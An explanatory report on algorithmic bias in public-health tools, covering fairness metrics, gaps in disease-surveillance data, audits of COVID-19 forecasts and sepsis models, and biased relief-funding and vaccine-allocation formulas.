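# Algorithmic bias in disease surveillance, mental-health prediction and chronic-disease risk scores: documented cases and the groups most affected

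## What does it mean for a health algorithm to be biased, and how is it measured?

Health agencies, hospitals and schools use algorithms to track outbreaks, find people at risk of suicide or depression, and estimate who will develop diabetes, heart disease or kidney disease. Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how well such a tool predicts for different groups, or in what it gives them, that puts one group at a disadvantage. The groups are usually defined by race, sex, age, income, location or sexual orientation.

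In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) use "algorithm" to mean any automated rule that supports a clinical decision, from the age at which mammography starts to an AI model that reads retinal scans. Even a simple age cut-off can put a group at a disadvantage. They cite US research finding that screening would have to begin ten years earlier for Black patients than for White patients to detect breast cancer at similar rates.

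### Surveillance, screening and risk prediction

Disease surveillance estimates how much disease a population has, and where. Hall gives the current US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) definition as the "ongoing, systematic collection, analysis, and interpretation of health data". An error in surveillance can make the recorded rate for a whole district or community too low or too high. Such errors are hard to catch because there is no complete count to compare with the estimate. Places that test more also find more disease. The Health Journalism Glossary entry *Surveillance bias* gives the example of cities that appear to have more COVID-19 than the countryside when they may only have better access to tests.

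Screening is used to find people who have a condition now and may not know it. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes its purpose as identifying people at higher risk in a population that seems healthy. Risk prediction estimates who will develop a condition later. Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues (2023) examined diabetes tools of both kinds in *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*. The US Prediabetes Risk Test is a short questionnaire on which a score of five or more leads to a blood test. The Framingham Offspring Risk Score estimates the chance of developing diabetes over the next eight years. A laboratory can check the questionnaire's result within days, but checking the forecast takes eight years of records, which is one reason audits of risk scores so often use old data.

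### The measures, with an invented example

A screening or prediction tool usually gives each person a score, and whoever runs it picks the threshold above which it flags people for action. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 10,000 people each. In each group, 100 people have the condition, a base rate of 1%, and the tool flags 1,000 people. It flags 60 of the 100 people with the condition in Group A but only 30 of the 100 in Group B.

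| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| True cases | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| People flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Cases found | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Cases missed | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 6% | 3% | 4.5% |
| False positive rate | 9.5% | 9.8% | 9.6% |
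| Accuracy | 90.2% | 89.6% | 89.9% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, and the false negative rate is the share that it misses. If a developer publishes only the pooled sensitivity of 45%, that figure is wrong for both groups. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true cases. A nurse who phoned everyone flagged would reach a sick person in 6 out of 100 calls in Group A and 3 out of 100 in Group B.

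The last two rows of the table barely differ between the groups. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the tool flags. Each group has 9,900 such people, so 30 extra false alarms barely change the rate. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is an even worse guide, because a tool that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate here.

Whether a false positive or a false negative does more harm depends on how the result is used. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) focuses on patients whom an algorithm wrongly calls healthy, because they get no treatment when they most need it. A false positive does little harm if it leads to a blood test but a great deal if it leads to a police visit.

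Real patients show the same pattern as the invented ones. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) tested models that predict which emergency-department patients will be admitted. One model had a sensitivity of 61% overall, with 65% for White patients, 54% for Black patients and 49% for Hispanic patients. But its accuracy was 75% for White patients, 79% for Black patients and 80% for Hispanic patients, so comparing accuracy alone would suggest that the model served White patients worst.

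AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a tool ranks a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it ignores the threshold, AUC can miss bias. If every score in one group fell by ten points, the ranking within that group and its AUC would stay the same, but fewer of its cases would score above the threshold. When the emergency-department researchers added race to their model's inputs, the overall AUC stayed at 0.84, but sensitivity fell from 54% to 43% for Black patients and from 49% to 39% for Hispanic patients.

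The same threshold can also catch different shares of cases at different hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied a commercial tool that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, each of which ran a version tuned to its own records.

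Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches the rate at which the outcome occurs. If a tool puts 100 people at a 20% risk, about 20 of them should fall ill. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) lists calibration among the three things most worth checking, along with how well a model separates cases from non-cases and whether it leads to better decisions. A miscalibrated model systematically leads to too much or too little treatment. A tool can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for particular groups. If the invented tool assigned every flagged person a risk of 4.5%, it would be right on average, too low for Group A and too high for Group B. The Framingham diabetes score had a similar problem. Cronjé and colleagues calculated that, for a sample of US adults surveyed in 1999–2000, the score predicted diabetes by 2007 in 7% of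 White adults and 6% of Black adults, while national records for those years showed 5% and 8%.

All of these measures compare a prediction with a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The label is often a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) gives the example of cancer screening. Affluent communities get more screening, so their records contain more diagnoses of thyroid and breast cancer, and a model trained on those records would direct still more screening to them. The model could still have excellent sensitivity, AUC and calibration, because it would be predicting recorded diagnoses correctly. Finding the fault requires knowing how the records were produced, which cannot be learned by reanalysing the same data.

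### Worse accuracy, unfair allocation and true differences in disease

The hypothetical tool flags 1,000 people in each group, so a programme that helped everyone on the list would offer each group the same number of places, even though the tool is more accurate for one group than the other. A tool can also be equally accurate for both groups but allocate help unevenly, as when a US care-management algorithm predicted cost instead of illness and so gave Black patients the same scores as healthier White patients.

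Paulus and Kent distinguish "algorithmic bias", which is worse performance in a subgroup because of a model's design, data or sampling, from "fairness", which concerns how something is divided among people with competing claims to it. A patient deciding whether to take a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, needs only an accurate estimate of risk, as does the doctor. But when a high score brings something scarce, such as a donor organ or a place in a disease-management programme, or something unwelcome, such as involuntary commitment, even a perfectly accurate score does not settle who should get it. Most tools that public health agencies and schools run raise this question of fairness, since they ration attention or impose it. Both worse accuracy and unfair allocation count as bias in the broad sense, but they call for different evidence. Measuring accuracy requires data on outcomes, while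 judging allocation requires a record of who got what and a view about who should have.

A true difference in disease rates can look like bias in the figures. Suppose Group C also has 10,000 people but 200 cases, and the tool has the same sensitivity and false positive rate as in Group A. It finds 120 cases among about 1,050 flagged people, so its PPV is 11%, compared with 6% in Group A. The PPV is higher only because the disease is more common in Group C. Such differences in base rates are also why, as Paulus and Kent explain, a well-calibrated tool with a single threshold cannot have equal error rates across groups.

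The emergency-department model, for example, was generally well calibrated in every racial group. Its published sensitivity, specificity (the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged) and accuracy together imply that hospitals admitted about 44% of the White patients in the data, 28% of the Black patients and 25% of the Hispanic patients. When base rates differ this much, a gap in sensitivity is almost unavoidable at a single threshold. The gap still matters, because the model missed half of the Hispanic patients whom hospitals admitted. The performance figures are also not enough to determine why admission rates differed. White patients may have arrived older and sicker, or clinicians may have admitted Black and Hispanic patients less readily when they were equally ill. In the second case, good calibration would mean that the model's predictions matched a biased record.

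### Four grades of evidence

Claims that health algorithms are biased vary widely in the strength of their evidence. They can be graded, from strongest to weakest, as an audit of a deployed tool against outcomes, a research model tested on real patients, a test with invented patients, and an assertion without data. The grades rank how much a finding can show about harm to actual people, and a careful study of a lower grade may still be better work than a sloppy one above it.

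Wong and colleagues audited Epic Systems' updated sepsis model after it went live in four US health systems. Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were running the model in August 2025. The researchers compared its performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity across 227,091 patient encounters, of which 7,401 met the criteria for sepsis. AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems. Differences in performance between patient groups followed how common sepsis was in each (older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients had higher rates), and the model did not perform markedly better or worse for any group than its sepsis rate would suggest.

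Even so, this evidence has gaps that matter for assessing bias. The subgroup comparison relied on AUC, which can fail to show that one group's scores are all too low. The study excluded 30% of the sepsis encounters at Michigan because the tool gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. It also counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would count as non-cases, so the audit would not detect whether clinicians overlooked sepsis more often in one group.

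*Comparison between machine learning methods for mortality prediction for sepsis patients* (2022) belongs to the next grade down, research models tested on real patients. The researchers used data on 5,783 intensive-care patients with sepsis from a public database to train and test sixteen classifiers that predicted which patients would die in hospital. Most of the classifiers had a significantly lower AUC for Asian and Hispanic patients than for the whole test set, and AUC was also lower for Spanish speakers. Sex, marital status and type of insurance made little or no difference. The sixteen results are not fully independent, because every classifier used the same three inputs: age and two standard severity scores. No hospital had used these models, so the study shows what could go wrong with such a model but not whether any patient was harmed.

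In a test with invented patients, researchers write a case description, change one trait such as race, and see whether the output changes. The test is based on counterfactual fairness, which Chakradeo and colleagues describe as the principle that a prediction should stay the same if only the sensitive trait were different. This design isolates the effect of that trait, which hospital records rarely allow. However, invented patients have no outcomes. If a tool rates one version of a patient as more suicidal than the other, the test shows that the trait affected the rating, but there is no correct rating to compare it with. Real patients also seldom differ in only one respect.

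Assertions without data need checking because they can look like findings. *Algorithmic bias in public health AI* (Joseph, 2025), an opinion article published in July, covers the same kinds of tools and harms as this report, especially in low-resource settings. It gives four "real-world instances" of algorithmic bias, each with a numbered reference. A reader could easily take all four for findings, but the article's reference list supports only one.

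The example that holds up is the US care-management algorithm, for which Joseph cites the 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues that uncovered the problem. Joseph next claims that sepsis models from high-income settings were much less accurate for Hispanic patients because of unbalanced training data, citing Cronjé and colleagues. But Cronjé and colleagues studied diabetes scores, and their sample of 8,674 non-Hispanic White adults and 1,313 non-Hispanic Black adults included no Hispanic patients.

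A study of COVID-19 models in Boston is cited for the claim that India's digital health programmes shut out women, older adults and rural people by relying on smartphones, but the study concerns neither India nor phones. According to its abstract in CLAI's *AI bias evaluation framework published in JAMIA* (2022), it tested four models on the records of more than 56,000 patients of one Massachusetts hospital group and found slightly higher error rates for older patients in almost all of them. The last example is Aarogya Setu, India's contact-tracing app, which Joseph says failed to reach people without smartphones. The work cited for this is titled *The impact of bias on drift detection in AI health software*.

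Some of this may be due to misnumbered references, since the same list includes a paper on Aarogya Setu and two on mobile and remote health care in India, all of which Joseph cites elsewhere in the article. Misnumbering is less likely to explain the sepsis claim, because none of the 38 titles mentions sepsis. Joseph also states that models trained on city-level data in Brazil missed rural epidemics, but gives no model, disease or figure. *Artificial intelligence in public health* (2026) similarly describes "algorithmic prejudice" as a material harm and models built on urban data as blind to rural disease. It attributes the point about harm to "more recent analyses from low- and middle-income settings".

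A claim can be true even if its reference is wrong. A smartphone app quite plausibly misses people who don't have a smartphone. For sepsis, the nearest support is the intensive-care study, but its models predict death among patients who already have sepsis, not who will develop it. The deployed tool that predicts sepsis showed no major gap by ethnicity across four health systems. Joseph's sentence might still be true of some other model, but readers can't tell from the article which one.

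## Whom does infectious-disease surveillance data leave out?

A person with flu enters the official figures only if they feel ill enough to seek care, reach a clinic that takes part in surveillance and, often, take a test. The clinic or laboratory then has to report the result with enough detail to show who the patient was. People drop out at each step, and some groups drop out more than others. Coverage is the share of a group that appears in a dataset. An algorithm that tracks outbreaks has no information about anyone outside that share, so poor coverage of a group can lead to poor predictions for it.

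### From infection to record

Many people with flu never see a doctor. *The Burden of Influenza* warns that patients at surveillance clinics may not represent everyone in the community with the same symptoms, though this probably matters less for severe illness than for mild illness. People who refuse an uncomfortable swab may also differ from those who accept one.

These losses may be large enough to reverse the apparent link between poverty and flu. *Health inequities in influenza transmission and surveillance* (Zipfel, Colizza and Bansal, 2021) analyzed medical claims for flu-like illness from counties in 25 US states. Counties with more residents of low socioeconomic status appeared to have less flu. Yet other research finds about twice as many flu hospitalizations in the poorest areas as in the least poor, which suggests that poorer people caught flu but made fewer medical visits. When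 Zipfel and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for differences in care-seeking and in the database's coverage, those counties appeared to have more flu. That result depends on the model, and other researchers have interpreted the same pattern of less recorded flu in deprived areas as a sign that people there are less exposed to it.

Surveillance can miss patients even when they reach a hospital. In FluSurv-NET, a hospital network that covers about 9% of the US population, clinicians and hospital policies determine who gets a flu test. *Social Vulnerability, Intervention Utilization, and Outcomes in US Adults Hospitalized With Influenza* used data from this network and could include only patients whose home address matched a census tract. This excluded homeless and incarcerated people, and possibly rural residents who use post-office boxes, from a study of social disadvantage. *Influenza-related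 hospitalization of adults associated with low census tract socioeconomic status* reports that most surveillance systems record age, sex and race but rarely income or education. Researchers therefore need the patient's address to find the neighbourhood's poverty rate, which they use as a substitute.

### Records with blank fields

A case can be fully reported and still be useless for comparing racial groups if nobody recorded the patient's race. *Missing Race and Ethnicity Data among COVID-19 Cases in Massachusetts* (Spangler, Levy and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happened. The form a patient filled in might not include a question about race, and staff at the testing site might not ask. The laboratory's database might use different categories from the form. The state health department received the result, and local health boards could fill in some of the missing information when they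 phoned patients to trace their contacts.

Massachusetts officials had less complete data on patients' race and ethnicity when cases surged. Race was missing for 21.6% of cases in March 2020 and for 19.3% in November, after a quieter summer. Ethnicity, meaning whether the patient was Latinx, was missing for 32.2% and 29.1%. In both waves, cases from weeks of rapid local growth had 19% to 41% higher odds of lacking race or ethnicity data.

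Nationally, the gaps were larger. *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity* reports that up to late September 2020, CDC case records lacked race for 36% of patients and ethnicity for 47%. The share missing race ranged from 0.49% in Washington, DC, to 99.99% in Oklahoma. A year later, KPBS (2021) reported that 36% of the records lacked race or ethnicity, while only 1% lacked age or sex. By January 2022, race or ethnicity was still missing from 34% of case records and 67% of test records, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog Says That Racial and Ethnic Gaps Still Remain* (2022). CDC therefore could not reliably tell from the test data which groups were getting too few tests.

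*Completeness of Race and Ethnicity Reporting in Person-Level COVID-19 Surveillance Data* (2023) reports a lower figure for April 2020 to December 2021, with complete race and ethnicity data for only 39.4% of 47.9 million cases. The figure is lower partly because it is a share of all cases in CDC's totals, while the other figures are shares of the individual records that CDC held.

Whether missing race and ethnicity data hide inequality depends on whose records are incomplete. *Infectious disease surveillance needs for the United States* considers it plausible that they belong disproportionately to the most disadvantaged people, in which case the recorded gaps between groups would be too small. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* cites a study that supports this, in which most gaps in infection rates between minority groups and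 White people widened once the researchers accounted for missing race. The Massachusetts evidence fits only partly. Poorer towns had more missing data in the first wave, but towns with more Latinx residents had less missing ethnicity data throughout, and a town's share of Black residents made no difference. Younger people and men were more likely to have incomplete records, and residents of care homes, prisons and shelters were more likely to have no ethnicity recorded. These are patterns across towns and broad categories, so they cannot show which individuals went unrecorded.

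Even when a patient's race is recorded, it can be wrong. Only 0.15% of the Massachusetts patients who died had no recorded race, which makes death data look far more trustworthy than case data. But *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) cites CDC research on errors in the race and ethnicity given on COVID-19 death certificates. Deaths were under-reported by 33% for American Indian and Alaska Native people, compared with 3% each for Hispanic people and for Asian and Pacific Islander people.

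Some states' decisions about what to publish also left Native Americans out of public data. *Disparities Made Invisible* documents that Nebraska took down its COVID-19 dashboard, and with it all public data by race, from June 30 to September 20, 2021, during the delta surge. As of that December, New York did not report cases by race or ethnicity. Tribal epidemiology centers, which do public health work for Native communities, told federal inspectors that they had difficulty getting data from CDC and the states, according to HHS OIG's *CDC Found Ways To Use Data*. The inspectors recommended better access for the centers and better racial data overall, and closed the two recommendations as implemented in 2023 and 2025.

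Large gaps in race and ethnicity data were not inevitable. *Local Government Approaches to Combating COVID-19 Inequities* shows that the health department in Durham County, North Carolina, was missing race for at most 4.9% of cases and ethnicity for at most 6.3% in any quarter up to spring 2021. The department could therefore see that Hispanic residents, 14% of the population, accounted for 32% of cases.

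Missing data can distort an algorithm's output without putting any group at a disadvantage. In *Missingness and algorithmic bias*, Diemer and Naumova (2024) examined 9,407 outbreaks of foodborne disease in a US national database from 2009 to 2019. Three-quarters had complete start and end dates. In about 60% of these, exposure to the contaminated food had ended before the illnesses began, although analysts often assume that the two periods coincide. The 2,079 outbreaks without exposure dates had illness periods about 5.3 times longer, on average, than those with complete information. An algorithm that dropped incomplete records would therefore be trained mainly on short outbreaks, and one that filled in exposure dates from illness dates would often get them wrong.

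The researchers call this algorithmic bias, and it does systematically misjudge the length of outbreaks. But it would become a bias against people only if incomplete records were more common for some communities, such as those with understaffed health departments.

### Flu forecasts in poor neighbourhoods

Scarpino, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *Socioeconomic bias in influenza surveillance*, tested whether newer data could make up for the people whom clinics miss. They studied 305 ZIP codes in six counties around Dallas and Fort Worth, Texas, from 2007 to 2012, and tried to predict the number of flu hospitalizations one week ahead. Their predictions drew on three sources:

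- ILINet, CDC's main flu surveillance system, in which volunteer clinics report how many of their patients have flu-like symptoms.
- BioSense 2.0, which collects emergency-department records. The researchers used visits for upper respiratory infections.
- Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from the number of searches for symptoms and treatments.

The researchers sorted the ZIP codes by poverty rate into four groups with similar populations and fitted a separate model to each group. Poverty rates ranged from under 8% in the least poor group to over 21% in the poorest. The table shows the typical error in predicted weekly hospitalizations per million residents. For the first test, the researchers trained each model on the first 60% of weeks and used it to predict the rest. For the second, they predicted each week with a model trained on all the other weeks.

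| Test | Data | Least poor quarter | Second | Third | Poorest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later weeks | ILINet | 1.69 | 2.41 | 2.29 | 5.12 |
| Later weeks | Google Flu Trends | 1.38 | 1.34 | 2.16 | 2.68 |
| Later weeks | All three | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.12 | 2.64 |
| Each week in turn | ILINet | 1.45 | 1.81 | 2.63 | 4.04 |
| Each week in turn | Google Flu Trends | 1.33 | 1.64 | 2.61 | 3.63 |
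| Each week in turn | All three | 1.39 | 1.91 | 2.52 | 4.03 |

The poorest quarter had the largest errors whichever data the forecasts used. Adding the newer sources to ILINet halved that quarter's error in the first test but did not reduce it in the second. The forecasts were not consistently too high or too low in any quarter.

Scarpino and colleagues tested whether something other than biased data could explain why flu hospitalizations were harder to predict in the poorest ZIP codes. If flu peaked at different times in different poor neighbourhoods, their combined total would be harder to predict, but hospitalizations in the poorest ZIP codes rose and fell together more closely than anywhere else. Those ZIP codes were also no further apart than the others. Separate models for Dallas County and Tarrant County gave the same result, as did finer-grained ILINet data. Adding forecasts for the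 three better-off quarters of ZIP codes did not improve predictions for the poorest quarter. By elimination, the researchers concluded that the data probably under-sampled poor people or distorted their illness in some other way. They suggest that ILINet and Google have low coverage of poor people, and that emergency departments see many uninsured and Medicaid patients for problems that aren't emergencies, which would make flu harder to detect in BioSense data. The researchers could not check this directly because none of the three sources recorded patients' or users' income.

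The result suggests, but does not prove, that surveillance overlooks the poor. The study measured errors per resident, and the poorest quarter had two to three times as many flu hospitalizations per resident as the least poor. When the forecasts used all three data sources, the error for the poorest quarter was 1.8 times as large as for the least poor in one test and 2.9 times as large in the other. Relative to the number of people in hospital, then, the forecasts for poor areas may have been about as good as the rest. In a simulation, more hospitalizations made forecasting easier, but the researchers scored it by the share of variation explained, a relative measure that does not show that errors per resident should shrink. A hospital planning its beds would still care about the absolute error.

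### Phone locations checked against voter rolls

During the COVID-19 pandemic, CDC, the California governor's office and several cities used location data from the company SafeGraph. It collected locations from about 47 million US mobile devices, through apps whose users had agreed to tracking, and counted visits to shops, schools, churches and other places. SafeGraph did not know the users' age or race, so it checked whom the data covered by assigning each phone the average demographics of the neighbourhood where it was located at night. It added these up nationally and found the data well balanced. This method assumes that phone users resemble their neighbours, and a national total can hide large local gaps.

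In *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020) used polling places because every visitor had been counted and their age and race recorded. Their data covered 539,607 people who voted in person at 558 locations in North Carolina's November 2018 general election. To calculate coverage at each location, they took the number of phones on election day, subtracted the average for the day before and the day after, and divided the result by the number of voters. For example, a church that normally had 12 phones a day, had 42 on election day and received 1,000 voters would have a coverage of 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

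Coverage was lower at polling places where a larger share of voters were over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) or non-white (−0.11), though both correlations were weak. To test whether the buildings rather than the voters explained them, the researchers repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays. Neither correlation was as strongly negative on any of those days as on election day. Coverage was lowest at polling places with older, less white voters and highest at those with younger, whiter ones. Because non-white voters were younger on average, checking age or race alone would understate both gaps.

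Phone ownership could explain the age gap. In 2019, 96% of US adults under 30 had a smartphone, compared with 53% of those over 65. Ownership does little to explain the racial gap, since the rates were 82% among White people, 80% among Latinx people and 79% among African Americans. Differences in which apps people use, or in who agrees to tracking, might account for it, but SafeGraph did not disclose which apps supplied its data.

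Coston and colleagues then calculated the effect of handing out masks in proportion to phone traffic. Polling places with older, less white voters had 21% of the voters but would get only 13% of the masks, a shortfall of 37%. Those with younger, whiter voters had 25% of the voters and would get 33% of the masks. Ranking pop-up testing sites by phone traffic would also place a site about five ranks too low for every extra percentage point of voters over 65. These calculations describe a hypothetical policy and do not show where masks or tests actually went.

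The audit has other limits. It describes places, so it can't show that an individual older or Black voter was less likely to appear in the data. It covers only a fifth of the state's polling places, partly because the researchers dropped schools, where daily traffic varied too much. The voters at the remaining places did closely match the state's voters in age and race. Phone counts were a rough guide to turnout at all of them, and places with 20 extra phones had from about 300 to 2,300 voters.

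Even when phone data include a group, a model may predict its movements less accurately. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) tested a model that predicts where people will go next. Based on the demographic make-up of ZIP-code areas, the model's top 20 guesses included the right place 39.0% of the time for White users, 35.5% for Hispanic users, 34.6% for Asian users and 33.5% for Black users. Using counties instead of ZIP-code areas reduced the gap between White and Black users from 5.5 percentage points to 3.2. The model predicts movement, not disease, so any harm to a health forecast would depend on how the forecast used the model.

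### Searches, social media, sewage and news

Google Flu Trends tracked ordinary flu seasons well at first, but it was unreliable in the 2009 H1N1 pandemic and in several later seasons, and Google shut it down. Search data seem likely to miss poor communities. Scarpino and colleagues cite earlier studies in which poorer people used the internet less and searches did not reflect illness in their communities well. In Dallas–Fort Worth, forecasts based only on Google data were worst in the poorest quarter, but they were still better there than forecasts based only on ILINet, the older network of clinics.

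Surveillance based on social media may miss people who rarely post, but this gap has not been measured. Scarpino and colleagues note that signals from Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia correlate to some degree with typical seasonal outbreaks. However, a correlation for a whole country or city does not show whose illness the posts reflect.

Wastewater monitoring covers everyone connected to a sewer, whether or not they see a doctor, but samples from a treatment plant leave out homes with septic tanks or latrines. This gap biases the estimate for a district if infection rates differ between homes on and off the sewer.

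Software that scans news reports for signs of an outbreak can find only reports published in a language it processes. It could miss an outbreak, or detect it late, if the region has few news outlets or if only minority-language media cover it. Measuring this plausible gap would require an independent, dated list of outbreaks to compare with the software's alerts in each language.

### Audits of COVID-19 forecasts

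Abrar and colleagues audited forecasts from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from more than 50 research groups and which CDC used in its public communications. They scored 36 teams' weekly forecasts of county case numbers between July 2020 and October 2022 against the cases each county later reported, adjusting for population. They then checked whether the errors varied with a county's racial make-up, allowing for age, some health conditions, the state and the type of model.

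On the square-root scale that the researchers used, errors were 21.6% higher for Hispanic populations than for White ones, 2.4% lower for Black populations and 48.5% lower for Asian populations. These figures make sense as comparisons between a county made up entirely of one group and an entirely White county. Ten extra percentage points of Hispanic residents would then raise the error by about 2% on that scale, or 4% on the ordinary scale. The article instead presents the figures as the effect of each additional percentage point, which can't be right, because 21.6% compounded over 50 points would give a half-Hispanic county more than 10,000 times the error of a county with no Hispanic residents. The Asian figure is a long extrapolation, since the average county was 1.5% Asian. Errors were also 6.5% higher in small-town and rural counties than in large metropolitan ones, on the square-root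 scale.

The averages hide large changes between phases of the study. In the first phase, errors were about twice as high for Black and Hispanic populations as for White ones. In a later phase, they were 42.5% lower for Black populations and 8.2% lower for Hispanic ones.

Forecasts that used phone-location data were fairer on this measure than forecasts that did not, although the findings of Coston and colleagues might suggest the opposite. The excess error for Hispanic populations was 18.5% in models with phone-location data and 31.2% in models without it. For Black populations, models with the data had a deficit of 5.1% and models without it had an excess of 6.8%. Different teams built the two sets of models, so something other than the phone data may explain the difference.

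Some of the same researchers found a larger gap in *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization* (Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues, 2026), but unexpectedly, the errors were smallest in counties where Black people were the largest group. Their deep-learning model, trained on county cases and SafeGraph data from 2020, had an average error per 1,000 residents of 0.60 in those counties, 2.55 in mostly White counties and 2.78 in mostly Hispanic ones. Their method for evening out the errors narrowed the gap between Black and White counties in relative terms, but made the forecasts worse for every group.

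Both audits compared forecasts with reported cases, so low errors in Black counties may not mean that the models served them well. Where testing is scarce, a model that forecasts few cases will have low errors even if many people are ill. Abrar and colleagues cite evidence that Latino communities had less access to tests and that rural areas tested less.

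## Who lost when outbreak algorithms guided funding, testing and inspections?

Agencies harm people when they act on surveillance data with gaps, or on another number that only seems to measure need. Health agencies and hospitals have used scores and formulas to divide COVID-19 relief money, rank staff for vaccines, choose whom to test for tuberculosis and pick restaurants to inspect.

### Hospital relief tied to past revenue

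In 2020 the US Congress set aside $178 billion for hospitals and other health care providers. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) paid out the first $50 billion that April in proportion to providers' revenue, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Covid Funding Flaw Shortchanges Hospitals in Black Communities*. This formula involved no machine learning, but it shared a weakness with the care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, because both used money as a proxy for need.

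In a 2020 research letter in JAMA, Pragya Kakani, Ziad Obermeyer and two colleagues estimated COVID-19 relief funding for 3,124 counties, partly from actual payments and partly by applying the published formula to hospitals' 2015 cost reports. The average was $411 per resident, and counties with a disproportionately large share of Black residents received $126 more than other counties, according to CNN's *Covid-19 relief fund allocation may shortchange Black communities, new research suggests*. But among counties with the same funding, the disproportionately Black ones had a higher COVID-19 burden.

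NBER's *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding* gives the researchers' explanation that Black patients typically receive less treatment for a given diagnosis, so hospitals earn less from treating them. Hospital accounts support this. In *Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and Profits*, Himmelstein, Ceasar and Himmelstein (2022) found that the tenth of US hospitals with the largest share of Black Medicare inpatients took in less per patient day than all the others.

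Comparing counties with equal funding can make a formula look more racially biased than it is. If disproportionately Black counties had greater need on average, any formula that measured need badly for everyone would tend to leave them with greater need than other counties that received the same funding. Kakani and colleagues found that relief was largely unrelated to need, which alone could produce some of the gap. The lower revenue of hospitals with many Black patients is better evidence of a specifically racial cause, although a county short of money is affected in much the same way whatever the cause.

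HHS told CNN that it had chosen revenue so it could act quickly, and that other approaches "would have taken much longer to implement". It had delivered $62 billion in 40 days. Congress had also required it to use the most efficient payment systems practicable, and had not asked it to reduce health disparities. Obermeyer told Bloomberg that the country already had detailed data on hospital strain, case counts and conditions that make COVID-19 worse, such as heart disease. Case counts would also have been biased, since places with few tests recorded few cases, but the other two measures depend less on COVID-19 testing.

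Later payments targeted certain kinds of hospitals, including those with many COVID-19 patients. In *Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds*, Buxbaum and Rak (2021) studied 2,709 hospitals, which had received an average of $25.7 million each by early February 2021. Hospitals in communities with a very high share of Black residents had received meaningfully more than others, while those in communities with a very high share of Hispanic residents had received less, or no more. Fierce Healthcare reported researchers' finding that, without the payments for COVID-19 hotspots, hospitals treating many Black residents would have received substantially less than others.

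In *Association Between COVID-19 Relief Funds and Hospital Characteristics in the US*, Cantor, Qureshi and colleagues (2021) found that, among 952 recipients of hotspot payments, larger payments went to hospitals with more cases, but also to academic hospitals that had been wealthier before the pandemic. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, received less.

Federal inspectors later used the home addresses of each hospital's Medicare patients to trace about $43 billion of the targeted money to the neighbourhoods it served. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Targeted Provider Relief Funds Allocated to Hospitals Had Some Differences* (2023) compares neighbourhoods where more than 15% of residents were Hispanic with those where fewer than 5% were. The more Hispanic neighbourhoods received 16% less per person in rural areas and 6% less elsewhere. Using the same cutoffs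 for Black residents, the inspectors found that neighbourhoods with more Black residents received 32% more per person outside rural areas. They found no meaningful link between funding and poverty.

A separate pool of $9.7 billion for rural hospitals gave less per person to neighbourhoods with more Black or more Hispanic residents. Obermeyer told Bloomberg that HHS had divided this pool by revenue or by substitutes such as expenses and number of beds. In the same rural areas, the pools for COVID-19 hotspots and for safety-net hospitals, which serve many poor patients, gave more to neighbourhoods with more Black residents. This contrast would be expected if revenue was the problem. However, the correlations in the rural pool are weak (−0.12 for Black residents and −0.15 for Hispanic residents), and the inspectors caution that they do not establish a cause.

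The inspectors could not run the same test on the first $50 billion because HHS paid that money to parent companies rather than individual hospitals. They offered HHS their results to use in planning future emergency funding.

### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used an algorithm to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that the list included only seven of Stanford's more than 1,300 residents (doctors still in training), although many residents regularly treated COVID-19 patients. Higher-ranking doctors with a lower risk of catching the virus from patients got priority over them, according to ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020).

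A chief resident told colleagues that their youth and lack of an assigned "location" had probably counted against them in the algorithm, according to Newser's summary of the ProPublica story. Stanford did not comment to ProPublica on whether the algorithm was flawed. Age is a sensible input if the aim is to protect those most likely to become severely ill, but it does not measure exposure from work such as intubating infected patients. An assigned location might have captured that exposure.

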